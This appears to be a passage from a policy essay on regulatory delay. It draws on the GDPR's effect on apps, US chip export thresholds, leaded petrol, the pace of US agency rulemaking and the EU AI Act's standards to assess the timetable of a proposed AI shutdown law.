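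A better way to measure legal lag would be to count the parts of a law that stop making sense. By that measure, the AI Act has lagged less than the scores alone would suggest. It had one large gap, which legislators filled before passing it, and its computing threshold is now outdated.

### The GDPR and the missing apps

People who warn about the downsides of regulating technology often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked the availability of 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store each quarter between 2016 and 2019. The number available fell by almost a million, or about 32%, between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. The number of new apps each quarter fell by 47%.

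Losing apps that nobody uses would do consumers little harm, so the economists also counted the new apps that became popular. The number that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. This suggests that developers couldn't reliably predict which apps would succeed, because otherwise a costly law would have discouraged mainly the failures. Janßen and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps. The estimate leaves out privacy benefits that users don't notice, so it doesn't show whether the law did more good than harm.

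Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had probably removed many of the missing apps itself. In December 2017 it announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical version, and it was getting better at detecting copies and privacy violations. On a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied, the store lost 116,654 apps, and by the end of April another half a million had gone. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable drop. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law drove out a third of the world's apps.

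This criticism weakens the finding about departures more than the one about new apps. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's clean-up had no direct effect. Something other than the GDPR could still have reduced new apps on both stores at once. The economists could not find a good comparison group of apps that the GDPR didn't cover, because the law applies to any company that handles Europeans' personal data, wherever it is based.

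Their survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had developed. These figures count developers, not apps, and leave out anyone who had already quit the business. The law probably did discourage some useful apps, but the number is uncertain, and the headline figure of a third is too high to rely on.

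The GDPR is also a poor example of early law, because Europe had regulated personal data since 1995 and the app market was already ten years old. It is better evidence of the burden that broad duties place on small developers, so it is relevant to the AI Act's high-risk duties, which will apply to many small companies. It has little relevance to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would cover only large companies.

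### Chips designed to fit the limits

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that met both of two numerical thresholds. The first was 4,800 for a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processed. The second was 600 gigabytes a second for the rate at which the chip could exchange data with other chips.

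Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within about a month, the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later sold them the H800, a similarly modified version of its more powerful H100. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

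In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange test and added one based on a chip's performance per unit of area. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose score of 148 × 16 = 2,368 was just below a new limit of 2,400. The H20 was much slower than the H100 at calculation, but it could read its memory faster, which matters a great deal for inference. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, because of its memory and data-exchange speeds, but it reversed that decision three months later.

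The US Commerce Department took a year to correct its first rule on chip exports. That is fast for a regulator, and was possible because export controls are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public. Nvidia needed only weeks to adapt. Revising the limits more often would have shortened the delay, but the bigger problem was that officials kept limiting one aspect of chip performance while customers could make do with another. A vaguer rule would have been harder to design around, though Nvidia would have had to guess what it was allowed to sell.

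This experience applies fairly directly to thresholds based on the computing power used for AI models, since developers can also substitute one kind of computing for another. It could also apply to the AI Kill Switch Act. If the bill's revenue test covers each system separately, a developer that replaced its models every few months might rarely have a model old enough to meet it.

### Seventy years of leaded petrol

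Leaded petrol is among the best-documented cases of harmful delay. American companies began selling it in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. In 1924, several workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use might cause chronic illness and urged the government to keep studying the risk. The government did not follow up properly, and scientists paid by the industry did most of the research for about 40 years.

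The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first limited lead in petrol in 1973 and cut the permitted amount by about 90% in the mid-1980s. A ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles followed in 1996. Between 1976 and 1980, as the use of lead in petrol fell by about half, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%. The EPA estimated that its final large cut would cost about $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits of more than $7 billion. Most of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in adults, but the remaining benefits were still about three times the cost.

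McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points per person. They combined blood surveys with records of petrol use, so the total depends on how much a given amount of lead is assumed to lower IQ. Even half that loss would be enormous for a product that had substitutes.

A ban in 1926 would have required officials to act on a suspicion, since nobody could yet measure the slow effects on children. The clearer mistake was to let sales resume without funding independent research into those effects, because waiting for evidence makes sense only if someone is collecting it.

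The closest parallels to leaded gasoline in AI are harms that build up gradually across millions of users, such as damage to children's learning or mental health. Victims of an attack by an AI agent, by contrast, usually notice it within days. Lead stayed in people's bones and in the soil long after sales stopped, whereas an AI company can quickly change or withdraw a hosted model. Far more people are studying AI now than studied lead in 1926, and developers release new models much faster than oil companies changed their fuel.

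Cases like this also give a biased picture of how often delay does harm. Historians write about leaded petrol because it turned out to be a disaster, but few people remember the products that officials worried about and left alone, and that never needed regulating. Lists of foolish early laws have the same bias.

### Why American agencies are slow

Many American legal scholars think federal rulemaking has become "ossified", meaning that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements that agencies struggle to issue rules. Much of the evidence comes from vehicle safety. Mashaw and Harfst describe in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began in 1966 by setting standards that forced carmakers to develop safer vehicles. Carmakers challenged the standards in court, and Mashaw and Harfst's earlier research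 found that the agency lost six of 12 cases about its rules but only one about a recall.

By the mid-1980s the agency had largely given up writing new rules and was recalling defective vehicles instead. When it returned to rulemaking around 2000, it mostly required technology that carmakers were already installing. Even then, a rule on stability control for heavy vehicles still took just over three years from proposal to completion, according to the Eno Center for Transportation.

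Mashaw and Harfst think deferring to the industry's timetable "may well have cost lives", and airbags are their main example. Regulators first proposed requiring automatic crash protection around 1970, but front airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until the 1998 model year. The agency estimates that they had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017. Early airbags also killed nearly 300 people, mostly children and small adults. This was partly because the agency's crash test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, so the bags had to inflate with great force. The agency relaxed the test in 1997. The delay almost certainly led to many more deaths than the badly designed test did.

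A recall resembles an AI shutdown order because officials act against a product already in use over a particular fault. Courts accept such decisions more readily than general rules about what every company must build. Mashaw and Harfst report that recalls have had no demonstrable effect on overall vehicle safety, even though in some recent years the agency recalled more vehicles than Americans bought new. An AI regulator with strong power to stop models but weak power to set standards might likewise halt many faulty models without making later ones safer.

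Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, doubt that the problem is widespread. They collected 2,792 rules that the Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990 and compared those from before 1976 with those from after the new requirements took hold.

| Department of the Interior | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished within 200 days of proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
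| Finished within a year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Proposals that became rules | 89% | 88% |

The department got slower, but it still finished about 90% of the later rules within two years, and fewer than 1% of all the rules took five years. It also issued over 50% more rules a year than before. Some of the extra time went into explaining decisions. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because officials had begun to answer the public's comments properly.

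Other research has similar findings. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies, whose answers suggest that their agencies issue many rules, and quickly. The law professor Cary Coglianese has also disputed the vehicle-safety example, telling a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the supposed shift from rules to recalls does not stand up to empirical scrutiny.

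The law professor Richard Pierce defends the ossification thesis in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. He argues that people who know each agency's work can best judge how long is too long, and that a great many of them consider the delays a serious problem. Their judgment deserves weight, although they may remember the worst cases best. The Interior figures are also incomplete. They exclude any years an agency spent preparing a proposal before publishing it, and any rules that officials never proposed because they expected to lose in court.

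Both sides can be right, because an average rule is much easier to make than a contested one. The Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, but fewer than 60% of its rules on endangered species. Those rules involve disputed science and powerful opponents, as rules for frontier AI would.

Asbestos shows how long the wording of a statute can delay a contested ban. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products and issued it in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban because the agency had not shown that it was the least burdensome way to control the risk, as the statute required. Congress removed that requirement in 2016, and the agency banned the last type still in use in the United States in 2024, 33 years after the ruling. The delay did less harm than its length suggests, since American consumption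 had already fallen by more than 90% from its peak when the court ruled, partly because victims were suing manufacturers.

These figures make the AI Kill Switch Act's timetable look unrealistic. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to draft rules on shutdown, consult the public and publish the final version. For most of its later rules, the Interior Department took more than 200 days just to get from a published draft to a final version. Homeland Security could issue temporary rules without consultation, but carmakers' success in court suggests that AI companies would have a good chance of overturning them.

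### Chosen delay and weak capacity

Some regulatory delays are useful, and removing them would mean losing their benefits. Public comments slow down American agencies, but they can expose mistakes before a rule takes effect. The EU waited a year after its duties on general-purpose models began before enforcing them, which gave companies time to adapt.

Europe's postponement of the high-risk duties is different because the EU had planned to have the standards ready in time. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have those standards before the duties applied. CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline for the standards, then missed the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025. The European Parliament's timeline also lists slow progress in setting up national authorities among the problems the postponement was meant to address.

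Passing the Act sooner would not have prevented this kind of delay, because the same bodies would have had to write the same standards. More staff and earlier preparation might have shortened it without taking away anyone's chance to comment or object. Giving companies more time doesn't guarantee that they will use it. Developers had two years' notice of the GDPR, but Google searches for it and discussion on developer forums peaked only in the quarter it took effect. In Janßen and colleagues' survey, 36% of the German developers said they didn't know enough about its details.

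The next delay of this kind may involve standards for general-purpose models. CEN and CENELEC published their first AI Act standard, on quality management, in October 2026, 41 months after the Commission requested it. By then the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. If it did so in December 2026 and the work took as long, the first would appear in May 2030. Companies can follow the code of practice until then, but only an official standard gives them a presumption that they comply with the law.
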